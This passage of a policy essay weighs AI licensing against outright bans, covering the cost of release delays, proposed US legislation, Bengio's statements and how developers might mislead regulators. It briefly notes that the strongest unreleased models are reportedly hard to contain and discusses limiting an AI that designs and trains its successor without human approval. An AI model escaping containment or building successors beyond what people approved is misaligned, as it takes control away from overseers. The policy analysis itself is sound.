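Licensing delays useful models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose each new model brings $30 billion a year more in benefits than the model it replaces. A 30-day delay would then cost about $2.5 billion (30 ÷ 365 × $30 billion), and four delayed releases a year would cost about $10 billion. To justify that cost, licensing would have to prevent at least $10 billion of expected harm a year, for example by cutting the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point.

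Someone who puts that yearly chance at 10 percent will find this easy to believe, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent will think that even a perfect licence costs ten times what it saves. Much of the dispute about the burden of licensing is therefore about the size of the danger, and better estimates of compliance costs won't settle it.

This calculation leaves out some drawbacks of strict licensing. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned that the American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. If customers moved to less careful suppliers, a strict licence could increase the danger. Strict licensing may also hinder safety research. The June order would have barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using its best models, and some of those employees presumably work on safety. Rules that discourage companies from publishing model weights also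 make independent research harder, because researchers can examine an open model without asking its developer for access.

Supporters can limit the burden of licensing by applying it only to the few developers at the frontier and setting deadlines for decisions. GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks after its limited launch, so the wait probably did little harm. But two weeks may not be enough for officials to examine a model's safety thoroughly.

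### Refusing every applicant

If a licensing authority applied strict conditions honestly, every developer might fail them. A licence for the most advanced work would almost certainly have to require containment, and people inside OpenAI and Anthropic have said that the companies' strongest unreleased models are hard to contain. Some people conclude that no current developer should get such a licence.

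Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI systems that far exceed human ability or show certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published a statement on 8 October urging people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. That advice was not about licences, but in 2025 Bengio had also signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely. Such a prohibition is much like a licence with two conditions that nobody can yet meet.

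A clear advantage of a ban over a licence is that Company B can't get round it with a good safety document. The authority would not have to decide whether B's testing was adequate, and nobody could mistake the authority's silence for approval. But B would still have a reason to mislead. It could claim that its model fell just short of the forbidden level, or hide a training run, so inspectors would still need access to its computers and records.

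The bill's definitions may be its weakest part. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems people already use. A narrower definition would avoid that, but it might make it easier for B to stay just outside the law. A licensing authority could look at each system separately, which is fairer to companies with harmless systems but also gives companies more opportunities to persuade the authority.

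Defenders of licensing also argue that a permanent ban gives developers no reason to improve safety. If Company A knows which containment tests it must pass, it can spend money on passing them. Supporters of a ban can reply that a licence worth billions will also attract companies that only appear safe, and that a regulator under pressure from investors and the military may approve one of them. The regulatory approval of the 737 MAX makes this objection hard to dismiss. A legislature that shares this concern could refuse all applications for the most advanced work at first, and require its own vote before the regulator issued a licence.

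Bengio's advice creates a difficulty for either approach. An authority relies on people inside the companies to run honest tests and report dishonest ones, and its job becomes harder if they all leave. But a company can also use respected safety researchers to reassure the public while ignoring their recommendations. If researchers at Company B have never changed a launch by objecting, they might do more good by resigning and telling the authority why.

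In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Developers already use their models for parts of this work, so Congress would have to say how much of it a model may do. For example, Congress could forbid a model to design and train its successor without human approval, but let it correct an engineer's code. An inspector would then have to check whether the person who approved each step understood it.
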